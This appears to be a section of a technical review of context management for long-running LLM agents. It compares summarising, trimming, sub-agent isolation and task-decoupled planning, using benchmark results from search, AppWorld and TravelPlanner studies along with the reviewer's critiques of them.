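Hiding a mistake from an agent can make its later work less accurate if the mistake's effects persist. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 continued runs in which an agent had saved a wrong value to a plan. Rewriting the history so that the agent seemed to have saved the correct value lowered the share of the next few entries that the models got right from 50% to 44%. Leaving the mistake in the history and adding a truthful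 note with the correct value raised the share to 66%, compared with 51% for an uninformative note.

A failed web search changes nothing outside the agent's record, so deleting it from the record is less risky than deleting a booking error. The main risk is that the agent may repeat the search.

### Telling the agent to continue

Xia and colleagues prompted agents to keep going, up to twice per run, whenever an agent gave up or gave an uncertain wrong answer, but this barely changed how many runs ended inconclusively. On BrowseComp, the share fell from 58.2% to 57.8% for GLM-4.7 and from 53.4% to 53.0% for Qwen3.5. On the other two benchmarks, neither model's rate changed by more than 0.2 points. The prompt left the whole record of the run in the context, including the agent's own conclusion that it could not find the answer.

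*Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents* (2026) describes a similar problem in a research agent, which tended to write its report after a single shallow pass. Rewording the prompt did not solve it. An outside program that blocked the agent's attempts to finish made it search longer, though in one run the agent still ended with the baseline it had started from.

Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SearchAuditor*, compared continuing an old record with starting afresh. They took 213 questions that Kimi K2.6, another open-weight model, had answered wrongly, and tried three ways to recover:

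- A fresh run from the original question fixed 20 of them.
- Cutting the failed run back to the step where it seemed to have gone wrong, and telling the agent to reconsider its approach, fixed 12.
- Cutting it back to the same step and adding specific advice, written by GPT-5.5 after it had studied the failure, fixed 37.

For a smaller model with 300 failed runs, starting afresh led to 15 correct answers, a vague hint in the old record to 14, and good advice to 31. Starting afresh was therefore only slightly better than a vague hint. Good advice helped more than a clean context, but it is much harder to get, because an agent in the middle of a task doesn't know that its answer will be wrong.

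### Shorter contexts lead to longer searches

Xia and colleagues then compared seven ways of keeping the context short. Three use compaction, which summarizes the context. One does this at a set length, another every ten steps, and the third when at least half of the last ten steps show the agent struggling. Three other methods use trimming. The seventh, FoldAgent, isolates subtasks in sub-agents. The set length was 32,000 tokens on the two live-web benchmarks and 96,000 on BrowseComp-Plus.

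The table gives each method's average accuracy over the three benchmarks, and in brackets the average number of tool calls per question on BrowseComp.

| Method | Qwen3.5 | GLM-4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Monolithic history | 54.4% (21.7) | 51.8% (27.7) |
| Summary at a set length | 59.3% (57.7) | 60.4% (62.8) |
| Summary every ten steps | 60.7% (53.7) | 58.2% (65.3) |
| Summary when struggling | 59.3% (53.4) | 60.3% (58.6) |
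| Keep only the last tool result | 60.3% (40.8) | 59.5% (46.3) |
| Keep the results of the last three steps | 60.1% (40.5) | 59.9% (50.3) |
| Keep the last three, plus a summary at a set length | 62.9% (46.8) | 60.2% (50.1) |
| Isolated subtasks (FoldAgent) | 64.9% (57.4) | 57.5% (65.8) |

Every method beat the monolithic history by 5 to 11 points on average but used far more tool calls. Isolating subtasks was best for Qwen3.5, with 2.6 times as many calls on BrowseComp. For GLM-4.7, it had the lowest average of the seven methods but still beat the monolithic history by 5.7 points.

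Xia and colleagues conclude that isolation suits models that are strong agents, since the main agent has to decide what to delegate and when. The evidence for this is weak. They rank the two models by their scores with a monolithic history, which differ by only 2.6 points. GLM-4.7's scores with the seven methods are also within three points of one another, and repeated runs of a single method on one benchmark often varied by about that much. GLM-5.0's results give the claim some support. On BrowseComp it scored 44.6% with a monolithic history, 54.2% with the trimming method that worked best for Qwen3.5, and 60.0% with isolation.

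The gains came from runs that no longer stopped early. With isolation, the share of Qwen3.5's runs on BrowseComp that ended inconclusively fell from 53.4% to 6.4%. Accuracy rose from 35.0% to 54.0%, but the share of runs that used up their 100 steps without an answer rose from zero to 30.4%. Fewer than half of the runs that would have ended inconclusively reached a correct answer, and most of the rest ran out of steps.

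The same trade-off appears when the agent lets its record reach different lengths before summarising it. The results below are for Qwen3.5 on BrowseComp, and each accuracy is followed by its standard deviation over five runs.

| Summary at | Accuracy | Tool calls | Inconclusive failures | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 tokens | 46.6% ± 0.9 | 57.7 | 2.4% | 38.0% |
| 48,000 tokens | 45.2% ± 5.2 | 50.6 | 7.2% | 26.4% |
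| 64,000 tokens | 45.0% ± 2.9 | 41.7 | 20.2% | 16.0% |
| Never | 35.0% ± 3.6 | 21.7 | 53.4% | 0.0% |

Summarising at 64,000 tokens, a quarter of the window, raised accuracy by 10 points. Lowering the threshold to 32,000 nearly eliminated inconclusive failures and added 16 tool calls per question, but raised accuracy by only 1.6 points, which is within the noise. The same change raised accuracy by 2.8 and 4.0 points for two of the trimming methods.

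Xia and colleagues describe these methods as test-time scaling because they improve results by using more computation while the model works on a question. They argue that a shorter context limits how many failed attempts the model can see at once, so it keeps searching instead of giving up. This is consistent with the result for the continue prompt, which asked for more effort but left the old record in place and had almost no effect. However, *CompAct-Bench* found that an agent may stop too soon if its summary presents a tentative finding as settled.

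More searching also has limits. Liang and colleagues examined 1,243 failed runs by eight agents. The agents that searched least often failed because they never looked in the right place. Those that searched most made this mistake less often, but more often mishandled the candidate answers they found or ignored one of the conditions in the question. In a quarter of the failed runs, the agent had retrieved text that contained the correct answer word for word.

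The limit of 100 steps may make the methods look worse than they are. It never stopped a monolithic run on BrowseComp, but it cut off 38% of the runs that summarised at 32,000 tokens. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the report on an open-weight model from the Chinese company StepFun, allowed up to 1,000 steps when testing context management on BrowseComp. With that limit, some of Xia's unfinished runs would probably have reached the right answer. Others would have kept searching at great expense, and a user may prefer an agent that gives up after 22 tool calls to one that makes several times as many and returns nothing.

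### Several runs instead of one

If part of the benefit comes from starting over with a clean context, running the monolithic agent several times should help too. Xia and colleagues ran it eight times per question and took a majority vote. This brought Qwen3.5 to 64.9% averaged over the three benchmarks, the same as a single run with isolated subtasks. On BrowseComp, however, the eight runs needed about 174 tool calls per question, compared with 57 for the single run.

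When an agent gave up or expressed doubt, its answer was usually wrong. Discarding those runs before the vote raised the average to 69.4% for Qwen3.5 and from 64.0% to 66.6% for GLM-4.7. Across both models and three ways of choosing the final answer, the gain was 2.6 to 4.9 points. However, 22% of Qwen3.5's confident answers on BrowseComp were still wrong.

For a fair comparison, the context-management methods were also run up to four times per question, and accuracy was compared at the same total number of tool calls. On BrowseComp and BrowseComp-Plus, where many monolithic runs end inconclusively, the best context-management method was more accurate than repeated monolithic runs. On xbench-DeepSearch, where fewer monolithic runs end inconclusively, repeated monolithic runs matched or beat it. Shortening the context therefore helped more than retrying mainly on questions where the agent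 would otherwise have stopped early.

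## Two studies in which shortening the history made agents worse

Every method of shortening the history made the search agents in Xia and colleagues' study more accurate. But in two experiments by other researchers, one with small bookkeeping puzzles and one with simulated phone apps, agents did best with their full history. The drop in performance when the history was cut shows what a shortened history has to preserve.

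### Success as a power of the number of steps

Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, starts from the same calculation as Sinha and colleagues. With a constant reliability of $r$ per step, an agent completes a task of $H$ steps with probability

$$P(\text{success}) = r^H.$$

An agent with a per-step success rate of $r = 0.99$ completes 92% of 8-step tasks but only 37% of 100-step tasks, since $0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$. It would look reliable on a benchmark of short tasks. The same exponential decline applies to working time. The forum post *agent economics a botec on feasibility* cites a 2025 analysis by Toby Ord in which an agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks completes about 25% of two-hour tasks and 6% of four-hour tasks.

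Dividing a task into subtasks does not change this arithmetic. Five subtasks of 20 steps all succeed with probability $(r^{20})^5 = r^{100}$, the same as one run of 100 steps. Under this model, scoped contexts help only if they raise $r$, and every handoff adds a chance to fail. If each handoff note contains everything later work needs with probability $q$, the divided task, with its four handoffs, succeeds with probability $r^{100}q^4$. Suppose shorter contexts raise $r$ from 0.99 to 0.995. The success rate then rises from 37% to 49% if $q = 0.95$, but falls to 32% if $q = 0.85$. The two designs break even at a $q$ of about 0.88.

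Mittal tested the law on nine models, six of them open models with between 1.2 billion and 671 billion parameters and three commercial ones. There were four kinds of synthetic task, each with a program that checked the answer exactly:

- **Ledger:** keep track of several account balances through a series of operations, then report one of them.
- **Refchain:** follow one variable through a series of assignments mixed with distractors.
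- **Cipher:** apply a series of edits to a short string in order.
- **ToolQA:** follow a hidden chain of nodes by calling an inspection tool, where each call reveals the next node.

Mittal compared three curve shapes for each of the 36 combinations of model and task. The geometric curve, $r^H$, fitted best in 28 of them. In the others, accuracy mostly held up until some length and then collapsed.

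In ToolQA, the only task where the agent chooses its own tool calls, the success rates look more like a sudden drop than a geometric decline.

| Model | 2 steps | 4 steps | 8 steps | 16 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 7% | 13% | 33% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 73% | 7% | 13% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 100% | 20% | 7% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | 20% | 53% | 0% | 0% |
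| Claude-3-Haiku | 100% | 47% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 93% | 67% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 100% | 87% | 13% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 100% | 67% | 27% |

If the success rate per step were constant, doubling the number of steps would square the completion rate. Qwen2.5-72B would then have completed about 76% of the 16-step chains, since $0.87^2 \approx 0.76$, but it completed 13%. Either it became less reliable per step as the chain grew, or something else went wrong in long runs. Formatting errors are one possible cause, since 21% of runs across the study contained a turn that the program could not read as a valid action, and that share rose with the number of steps. The figures are rough, because every rate in the table is a multiple of one fifteenth, which suggests only 15 runs per cell.

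Mittal also reports that accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third of long runs to 0.44 in the last third, and concludes that the risk of an error rises during a run. That conclusion does not follow, because one wrong balance in a ledger makes later balances wrong too, so average accuracy would fall even if the risk of a new error stayed constant. Sinha and colleagues avoided this problem by checking whether each running total followed correctly from the model's own previous total.

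### Why a reliability of 0.61 does not give 42%

Mittal uses the law to predict success on longer tasks. From an average reliability of 0.61 per step, the projected success rate is 42% at 8 steps (typical of the GAIA benchmark), 36% at 15, 33% at 20, 30% at 30 and 24% at 100. But multiplying 0.61 by itself once per step gives about 2% at 8 steps ($0.61^8$) and effectively zero at 100 ($0.61^{100}$).

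Mittal does not describe the calculation, but averaging in a different order would explain the numbers. Suppose 42% of the combinations of model and task have a reliability of 1, and the other 58% have a reliability of 0.33. The average is 0.61. At 8 steps the first group succeeds every time and the second almost never, so the average success rate is 42%. For the average to keep falling slowly to 24%, some of the reliable combinations must have a reliability slightly below 1. A reliability of 0.98, for example, gives a success rate of 85% at 8 steps and 13% at 100.

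If Mittal obtained the projections this way, they average combinations that nearly always succeed with ones that nearly always fail, so they are a poor guide to the chance that a particular agent will complete a particular task. An agent whose per-step reliability really was 0.61 would almost never complete 8 steps, and one at 0.999 would complete 100 steps about nine times in ten.

### Steps or length?

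To find out whether agents fail because of the number of steps or the length of the context, Mittal ran the three tasks other than ToolQA in three ways, with the same task instances each time:

- **Natural:** the model received one operation per turn and kept the whole history.
- **Compressed:** the model received one operation per turn but saw only a window of recent history and some carried-over state.
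- **Padded:** the model received all the operations at once, in a single turn.

The model did best in the natural condition at every length. Mittal measured the decline as the change in the log-odds of success each time the number of steps doubled. The slope was −0.44 in the natural condition, −0.69 in the compressed one and −0.40 in the padded one. The difference between natural and compressed was statistically clear ($p = 3\times10^{-6}$), and the difference between natural and padded was not ($p = 0.51$). A model that completes 90% of two-step tasks would complete about 61% of 32-step tasks with a slope of −0.44, and about 36% with a slope of −0.69.

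Mittal concludes that the decline comes from the number of steps, not the length of the context, and warns that cutting an agent's context to save money is likely to backfire. The warning is reasonable for this kind of cutting, because in the ledger task a balance that last changed 20 turns ago is outside the window, and the model can get it only from the carried-over state. Mittal does not specify what that state contained. The same kind of cut did not harm the running totals in Sinha and colleagues' test, because the latest total was always in the context.

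The broader conclusion has much weaker support, because no condition lengthened the context while keeping the number of steps the same. Despite the name of the "padded" condition, Mittal added no filler text to it and only changed how the operations arrived. The contexts were also short. Thirty-two brief operations and the model's replies take up far fewer tokens than the 64,000 tokens of Shakespeare that Rodionov and colleagues used, so there was probably little context rot for the compressed condition to reduce. The number of steps unsurprisingly mattered, since a task with more operations is harder.

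Mittal also did not test the shortened history on ToolQA, the one task in which the agent gathers its own information. Eight of the nine models date from 2024, and current models are far more reliable on such tasks. The study shows that cutting history by age can make a model worse when the task depends on old facts. Mittal's compressed condition did not test scoping, which selects history by subtask and would keep an old balance if the current subtask needed it.

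### Agents that can look things up again

In *Toward Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents*, Min, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether an agent can cope with a shortened history if it can retrieve whatever it loses. They used AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks in simulated apps for payments, music, files and contacts. The agent writes short pieces of code that call the apps, and both the apps and the code's variables keep their state, so if a list of payment requests disappears from the agent's context, it can fetch the list again.

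MiniMax-M3, a Chinese open-weight model, acted as the agent and also wrote the summaries. Whenever the context passed a set budget, either the model replaced its history with a structured summary, using the prompt from the open-source agent program OpenClaw, or the program dropped the oldest turns until the rest fitted. Each later summary had to incorporate the previous one.

On 147 development tasks, dropping old turns and summarising both did worse than keeping the full history, and smaller budgets did more harm. With budgets of 16,000, 8,000 and 4,000 tokens, dropping old turns worked as well as summarising or slightly better. Summarising was clearly better only at 2,000 tokens, with a pass rate of 72.8% against 42.2% for dropping turns. The harm was greater on tasks that took more steps with the full history, and this difference grew as the budget shrank.

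Compaction also made the agent less consistent. The share of tasks it solved in both of two runs fell further than the share it solved in at least one. So it could still solve many tasks, but no longer reliably.

On 168 separate test tasks, with a budget of 4,096 tokens and a limit of 50 steps, the results depended heavily on task difficulty. The last row shows results for a summary prompt that the researchers improved automatically, and the last column shows the same test with another Chinese model, Kimi-K2.7-Code.

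| History | All tasks | Easy | Medium | Hard | Solved in both runs | All tasks, Kimi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 85.7% | 95.6% | 87.5% | 75.4% | 77.4% | 82.7% |
| Oldest turns dropped | 63.7% | 92.1% | 69.8% | 33.3% | 53.0% | 58.3% |
| OpenClaw summary | 71.4% | 87.7% | 66.7% | 60.3% | 59.5% | 46.1% |
| Improved summary | 77.1% | 94.7% | 74.0% | 63.5% | 67.3% | 84.5% |

Dropping old turns lowered MiniMax-M3's score by only 3.5 points on easy tasks but by 42.1 on hard ones. Agents that lost old turns took many more steps on the medium and hard tasks, presumably to fetch the same information again, and some probably reached the step limit. Even when an agent can look up lost information, doing so takes extra steps, and the agent must first know that the information is missing.

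### Losing one's place in the task

Min and colleagues argue that a history also shows the agent where it is in the task, which a list of facts does not. The history is a sequence of actions and results that ends at the point the agent has reached. A summary replaces this sequence with a description of progress and plans, and the agent may not be able to tell from it what it has just done.

They tested this at the last decision of each run, where the agent had ended the task. They gave the model different versions of the history and sampled its next action ten times. At the 2,000-token budget, the model ended the task in 44.6% of samples with the summary, 66.6% with the full history, and 77.2% when the program had only dropped old turns. With the summary, the model more often kept acting or added an answer that the task did not require.

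This may be the same effect that helped Xia's search agents, which had been stopping too early. An AppWorld agent that keeps going after it has finished gains nothing and can do damage. A shorter history seems to make an agent less likely to stop, and whether that helps depends on whether it was stopping too soon.

In a second test, Min and colleagues varied how the model's context handled the latest batch of turns before each compaction. For every decision up to the next compaction, they compared the model's likely next actions with those it would choose from the full history, on a scale where 0 means no difference. The difference was 0.149 when the recent turns remained word for word after the old summary, 0.233 when the model had folded them into a new summary, and 0.289 when the researchers left them out. By this measure, summarising recent turns increased the difference by more than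 half as much as deleting them did.

The researchers resumed the agent from 590 compaction points for up to five actions, using either the summary or the text it replaced. With the summary, the first action produced about 11 more errors per hundred runs than with the original text. Repeated calls rose by only 3 per hundred at the first action and by more at the second, so the agent often hit an error before it started to fetch information again. In one case, the agent's code failed because a summary contained an incorrect variable name.

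These experiments do not show whether agents failed because the summary omitted something, because it misstated something, or because they did not use what it contained. The improved prompt provides indirect evidence about the cause. To make it, the researchers generated three summaries at each of 12 points and noted which led to the fewest errors and repeated calls. MiniMax-M3 used these comparisons to rewrite the prompt, and the researchers chose the best of five versions on the development tasks. With the new prompt, the summary kept the exact login tokens, amounts and identifiers that later code would need, and dropped the steps that had produced them. This raised Kimi-K2.7-Code's pass rate from 46.1% to 84.5%, level with the full history. Both prompts had the same budget, so most of Kimi's loss came from the contents of the summary.

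The improved prompt also contains a lot of advice about AppWorld, such as that "roommates" means people in the phone's contacts and that a particular call ends every task. The agent's standing instructions contain the same facts, but repeating them in each summary may have helped, so some of the gain might not carry over to other work. The budgets are also far below normal practice. According to *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, most agent programs compact when the context is 90% to 95% full, which in a million-token window is hundreds of times the 4,096 tokens used here. Min and colleagues ran a stress test of repeated compaction, and an agent that compacts once in a long session would probably suffer much less.

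### A few bad summaries do most of the damage

In *Adapting Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents with Counterfactual Continuations*, the same group (Min, Wu and colleagues, 2026) asked whether every compaction harms the agent a little or a few harm it a lot. They restored the apps to their state at each compaction, then ran the agent to the end nine times from the summary and nine times from the text before compaction. They allowed no further compaction in either case, so any difference came from that one summary.

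Let $d_i$ be the drop in the chance of success caused by the $i$-th summary in a run, measured in this way. They prove that

$$P_{\text{full}} - P_{\text{compacted}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i d_i\Big],$$

so the total loss is the expected sum of the individual drops. Between compactions the agent behaves exactly as an agent with no further compaction would from the same context, so its expected success does not change on average. Only the summaries shift it.

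Of 197 compactions, 151 made the rest of the run longer, but only 12 added more than five steps. Only 11 lowered the chance of success by more than half. In the 15 failed runs, 43 of the 67 compactions made no difference to the chance of success, while 27 compactions in successful runs lowered it. A run's outcome therefore does not show whether its summaries were good or bad.

The same difficulty arises in training. *RECAP* (2026), which trains agents to work with compaction, notes that the effect of one summary depends on many later actions and possibly on later summaries. *CompactionRL* (2026) kept the agent fixed, changed only the model that wrote its summaries, and found that task success depended on the quality of the summaries. It therefore trains the agent jointly on writing summaries and doing the task.

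### When nearly every summary fails

*T1* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a training fault that left agents with almost no usable summary of their earlier work. T1 is a Tencent model that works in a Linux terminal. In one training run, the context budget did not match the length of summary that the program requested, and 98.3% of attempts to write a full summary failed. The program used a short fragment of the history instead. Agents then repeated work they had already completed, the average number of turns rose from 22 to 30, and more runs hit their time limits.

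The fault was not obvious because the run kept producing trajectories and rewards. Longer trajectories can also be a good sign. In T1's main training run, the number of turns roughly doubled while agents passed more of the tests, so Yang and colleagues advise checking what the agent remembers after each compaction before penalising it for taking too long. They report the fault without an experiment comparing success rates with and without it, but the repeated work is what one would expect from an agent that cannot see what it has done. The AppWorld agents also repeated work, to a lesser degree.

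### Compacting when a subtask ends

If most summaries do little harm and a few do a lot, choosing when to summarize may help. *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* leaves that decision to the agent. At regular intervals, the program adds a short list of conditions to the context and asks the model whether to compact now or continue. The model should compact when it has resolved a subtask or is close to an answer, and wait when it is in the middle of a derivation or stuck. It has to support its decision with quotes from its own record. If it chooses to continue, the program restores the context to what it was before the question.

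On one search question, the agent had to establish four facts to reach the answer, "Medusa mushroom". These included the identities of the film-maker, Ray Harryhausen, and the 1981 film, *Clash of the Titans*. When the agent summarised after every two searches, it lost facts it had already verified and guessed "Morel mushroom". It kept all four facts and answered correctly when it summarised just after verifying each one.

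The researchers tested three open-weight models on 150 questions from each of three search benchmarks. The table gives average accuracy, with the cost per question in brackets. The fixed rule and the rule that keeps only the last three turns both take effect when the context reaches 30% of the window.

| Model | No compaction | Fixed threshold | Keep last three turns | Agent decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
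| GLM-4.7-Flash | 36.6% ($0.13) | 41.5% ($0.05) | 41.2% ($0.04) | 46.4% ($0.07) |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 54.6% ($0.19) | 59.3% ($0.06) | 59.6% ($0.06) | 63.9% ($0.08) |
| MiMo-V2-Flash | 48.9% ($0.25) | 54.7% ($0.14) | 55.4% ($0.10) | 59.2% ($0.13) |

Letting the agent decide when to compact was the most accurate method for every model, by about 4 to 5 points over the next best. It cost much less than keeping everything, though for two of the models it cost more than the fixed threshold. The accuracy gain depended on the list of conditions. When GLM-4.7-Flash could compact at any time without the list, its accuracy was 41.0%, about the same as with the fixed threshold.

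Agents that decided for themselves when to compact usually did so before they had used 30% of the window, so part of the gain might come from compacting earlier. That probably isn't the full explanation, since lowering the threshold added little accuracy in Xia's results. Summarising whenever the agent was struggling also did no better than a fixed threshold. *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* uses a nearly opposite rule, under which a stuck agent should wait before compacting. The end of a subtask seems to be a better time to compact than when the agent is struggling.

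The paper's experiments on competition mathematics show how much a badly timed summary can reduce accuracy. A small model, Qwen3-4B, summarised its work 12 times on each problem at fixed intervals. Its answer changed from wrong to right 1,486 times and from right to wrong 1,009 times (40.4% of these changes). If the program could have skipped the summary whenever the current answer was already correct, accuracy would have been 52.9% instead of 41.4%. A real agent can't know when its answer is correct, and with the list of conditions the model reached 45.5%. Without compaction it scored 38.9%, but it used only about 16,000 tokens per question, compared with 48,000 with compaction, so some of the gain from compaction came from more reasoning.

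None of this shows that better timing would fix the losses in AppWorld. The search agents did badly with their full history, so shortening it had more room to help. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* cites a similar case from Anthropic, which reported a 29% improvement on an internal search test just from deleting old tool results. In AppWorld, MiniMax-M3 did best with its full history, and even a well-timed summary would have to include the login token. The list of conditions has also been tried only on open-weight models, and stronger models may not need it.

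Programming may benefit from the same idea. *AutoCompact* (2026) trains a coding agent to choose when to compact its history, such as after finding the cause of a bug and before starting on the fix. The summary replaces the earlier history, but the original task stays in the context word for word. When the researchers ignored the trained agent's requests to compact, it passed fewer tests, so the gain did not come from the training alone. After compacting, the agent reads much the same text as a sub-agent that starts on the fix with the task and a handoff note. The main difference is who decides where one subtask ends and the next begins.

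## Task-Decoupled Planning: each subtask planned from its own context

An agent trained with *AutoCompact* decides where each subtask ends while it works. Task-Decoupled Planning (TDP), which Li and colleagues built to take apart the "entangled" history, sets most of these boundaries before the agent's first action. It divides the task into a graph of subtasks and gives each one its own context. TDP needs no training, only six prompts that give a language model different roles.

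### Planning one step at a time or all at once

In step-wise planning, as in ReAct, the model chooses one action, reads the result and then chooses the next. This lets it adapt quickly, but it can be short-sighted. On the trip to Santa Fe, a step-wise agent might book an expensive hotel in Denver because most of the budget is still there, and find out six steps later what the flights home cost.

In one-shot planning, the model writes the whole plan before it acts. This lets it weigh the parts of the trip against each other, but the plan is based on guesses. If the plan includes a flight from Denver to Santa Fe and there is none, the agent has to follow a broken plan or write a new one. Some systems, such as Plan-and-Act, revise the plan as results come in.

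Li and colleagues argue that in both approaches the agent works from one entangled record, a problem that this debate about how far ahead to plan does not address.

The argument is strongest against agents that keep revising a plan for the whole task, because each revision covers every subtask again. It applies less to a plan written before the first action, which has no history to be entangled with. Its weakness is that it rests on guesses, and separate contexts do not fix that.

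### From a task to a graph

TDP uses the model as a Supervisor, a Planner and an Executor. A run goes as follows.

1. The Supervisor reads the task and the list of available actions. It writes a list of subtasks, each with a description and the names of the subtasks it depends on.
2. The system finds the subtasks that are ready, meaning that everything they depend on is complete.
3. For a ready subtask, the Planner writes a short numbered plan of what to achieve, without choosing the exact actions.
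4. The Executor turns the next part of the plan into one action, and the environment returns an observation.
5. The Supervisor marks the subtask as completed, failed or in need of more steps. It can also give the Executor a sentence or two of guidance.
6. If the plan is not working, the Planner rewrites the plan for this subtask only. Li and colleagues call this node-local replanning.
7. Once all the ready subtasks have finished, the Supervisor reviews the graph, a stage called Self-Revision. It can reword unfinished subtasks, add new ones and remove any that have become unnecessary or impossible. The system then returns to step 2.

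For each subtask, the Planner and the Executor read the original task text and the subtask's node-specific context, which contains its goal, the results it depends on and its own steps so far. The Executor also reads the current plan. Because the task text is always included, a requirement such as the dog on the trip to Santa Fe reaches every subtask.

Information passes between subtasks in two ways. Results travel along the arrows of the graph, and Self-Revision writes new information into the descriptions of later subtasks. For example, it might change "find hotels in the chosen cities" to "find hotels in Peoria and Chicago".

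The separation may not be complete. The Self-Revision prompt gives the Supervisor a history of actions and observations, with instructions to examine all of it. If that history covers the whole task, the Supervisor still reads a monolithic record, though only once per batch of subtasks.

Wei (2026), in *From Agent Loops to Structured Graphs*, points out that TDP works on one subtask at a time even when several could run in parallel. Wei also objects that the model may replan repeatedly without progress, because TDP has no fixed sequence of remedies to exhaust first. TDP's prompt does tell the Supervisor to replan only when the plan is clearly failing, and a step limit eventually ends the run. But that limit covers the whole task, so one stuck subtask can use up the steps that the others need. Wei proposes keeping the graph fixed during each version of the plan and requiring a retry and then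 a local repair before a new plan, but reports no experiments.

### Five days in Illinois

Li and colleagues illustrate TDP with a query from TravelPlanner. One person wants to leave Colorado Springs for a five-day trip from 5 to 9 March 2022, visit two cities in Illinois and spend no more than $1,900. The query does not name the cities, so the Supervisor creates a subtask to find candidate cities. Two more subtasks, collecting flight information and finding accommodation, depend only on that one.

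While working on the flight subtask, the agent found no return flight from Peoria to Colorado Springs on the planned date. The Planner revised that subtask's plan to include other ways to travel and left the rest of the graph unchanged.

The context of the model looking for accommodation contains only the task, the candidate cities and its own searches. A single record would also contain the failed search for a return flight and lists of near-matching flights, with the same cities, the same dates and plausible prices.

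But the accommodation subtask also lacks the cost of the flights, which it needs. Its context does include the $1,900 limit, because that is part of the task text. The flight subtask likewise lacks the cost of the accommodation.

Suppose, with invented prices, that the missing return flight raises the cost of travel from $500 to $900. The context for the accommodation subtask shows only that one person has $1,900 for five days, and the model chooses rooms for $800. Meals cost $300. Each choice looked reasonable in its own context, but the trip now costs $2,000, up from $1,600 with the original flights. To stay within the budget, the model needed a context showing that only $700 was available for rooms.

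Self-Revision runs too late to help, after both subtasks have finished. An arrow from flights to accommodation would work better, because the accommodation subtask would then receive the cost of the flights. This would not slow TDP down, since it already runs the two subtasks one after the other. But the budget links every pair of subtasks on a trip, so a Supervisor that drew all such arrows would turn the graph into a chain. Even then, the accommodation subtask would not have the cost of the meals, which are planned later.

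The missing flight could also be a reason to change the hotels. If the traveller visited Peoria first and flew home from the other city, both hotel bookings would need new dates. The Planner cannot consider this option while replanning only the flights. Keeping a failure local helps when the other subtasks are independent of it, but here the hotel bookings depend on the flights.

TravelPlanner's tools reduce the problem. As agents search, they save details such as flight numbers, hotel names and prices to a notebook that lasts for the whole task. At the end, a tool called MakePlan writes the itinerary from the original query and the notebook. This puts the recorded costs in one context, but MakePlan can choose only from what the notebook contains. If the accommodation subtask saved one hotel at $800 and left out a cheaper one, MakePlan can't switch to the cheaper one. As a handoff note, the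 notebook carries the same risk of handoff loss.

Budgets in this benchmark also leave little room for error. *TravelPlanner* reset each budget using the cost of an itinerary that a person had made, since the original figures might have been too generous. Having everything in one context doesn't by itself keep the agent within budget. GPT-4-Turbo kept to the budget on 37.4% of the easy queries, which are mainly about budget, when its prompt contained all the necessary information, and on 10.1% when it had to gather the information itself.

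### Results on three benchmarks

Li and colleagues compared TDP with ReAct, Plan-and-Act and a one-shot planner that never revises its plan. They ran each method with DeepSeek-V3.2, an open-weight model, and with GPT-4o.

The TravelPlanner experiments used 120 tasks, 40 at each of three difficulty levels, with at most 50 steps per task. To pass, a plan must follow eight commonsense rules, such as a sensible route and no repeated restaurants, and meet all of the traveller's own requirements, called hard constraints, which include the budget.

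| Model and method | Plan delivered | Commonsense rules met | Plans meeting every commonsense rule | Hard constraints met | Plans meeting every hard constraint | Final pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2, ReAct | 100% | 60.5% | 0.8% | 15.0% | 2.5% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, one-shot | 91.0% | 61.1% | 1.7% | 10.0% | 3.3% | 0.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, Plan-and-Act | 82.5% | 55.2% | 0.8% | 10.0% | 3.3% | 0.8% |
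| DeepSeek-V3.2, TDP | 96.7% | 60.1% | 0.8% | 32.5% | 10.8% | 0.8% |
| GPT-4o, ReAct | 95.8% | 53.8% | 0% | 15.0% | 5.0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o, one-shot | 75.8% | 58.2% | 1.7% | 10.0% | 3.3% | 1.7% |
| GPT-4o, Plan-and-Act | 59.2% | 62.3% | 4.2% | 20.0% | 6.7% | 2.5% |
| GPT-4o, TDP | 94.2% | 59.3% | 0% | 20.0% | 6.7% | 0% |

With DeepSeek-V3.2, TDP met more than twice as many hard constraints as ReAct. Thirteen of its 120 plans met all of them, compared with three for ReAct, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance. With GPT-4o, TDP did only slightly better than ReAct and tied with Plan-and-Act.

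This led to hardly any usable trips. TDP produced one fully valid plan with DeepSeek-V3.2. With GPT-4o it produced none, while Plan-and-Act produced three. The commonsense rules were the obstacle, because at most one of TDP's plans met all eight. ReAct did just as badly on them with everything in one record, so isolation may not explain the failures, even though several of the rules, such as a sensible route and compatible transport, depend on more than one subtask. Li and colleagues do not report how often each method kept to the budget, so we can't tell from the table how much the missing prices matter.

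The paper reports average TravelPlanner scores of 34% for TDP and 30% for ReAct, using DeepSeek-V3.2. Each average is the mean of the six columns above, one of which is the share of tasks where the agent delivered any plan, so it is not a success rate.

The other two benchmarks had 100 tasks each. HotpotQA questions require facts from more than one Wikipedia article, and the agent had up to 30 steps to find them. In ScienceWorld, the agent carries out simple experiments in a text simulation, with up to 60 steps and partial credit for progress. The number of questions answered in the table was calculated by dividing the share of correct answers by the accuracy on answered questions.

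| Model and method | HotpotQA correct | HotpotQA answered | Accuracy when answered | ScienceWorld score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2, ReAct | 72% | 98 | 73.5% | 58.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, one-shot | 55% | 73 | 75.3% | 39.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, Plan-and-Act | 57% | 67 | 85.1% | 45.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, TDP | 73% | 85 | 85.9% | 56.2 |
| GPT-4o, ReAct | 73% | 100 | 73.0% | 50.6 |
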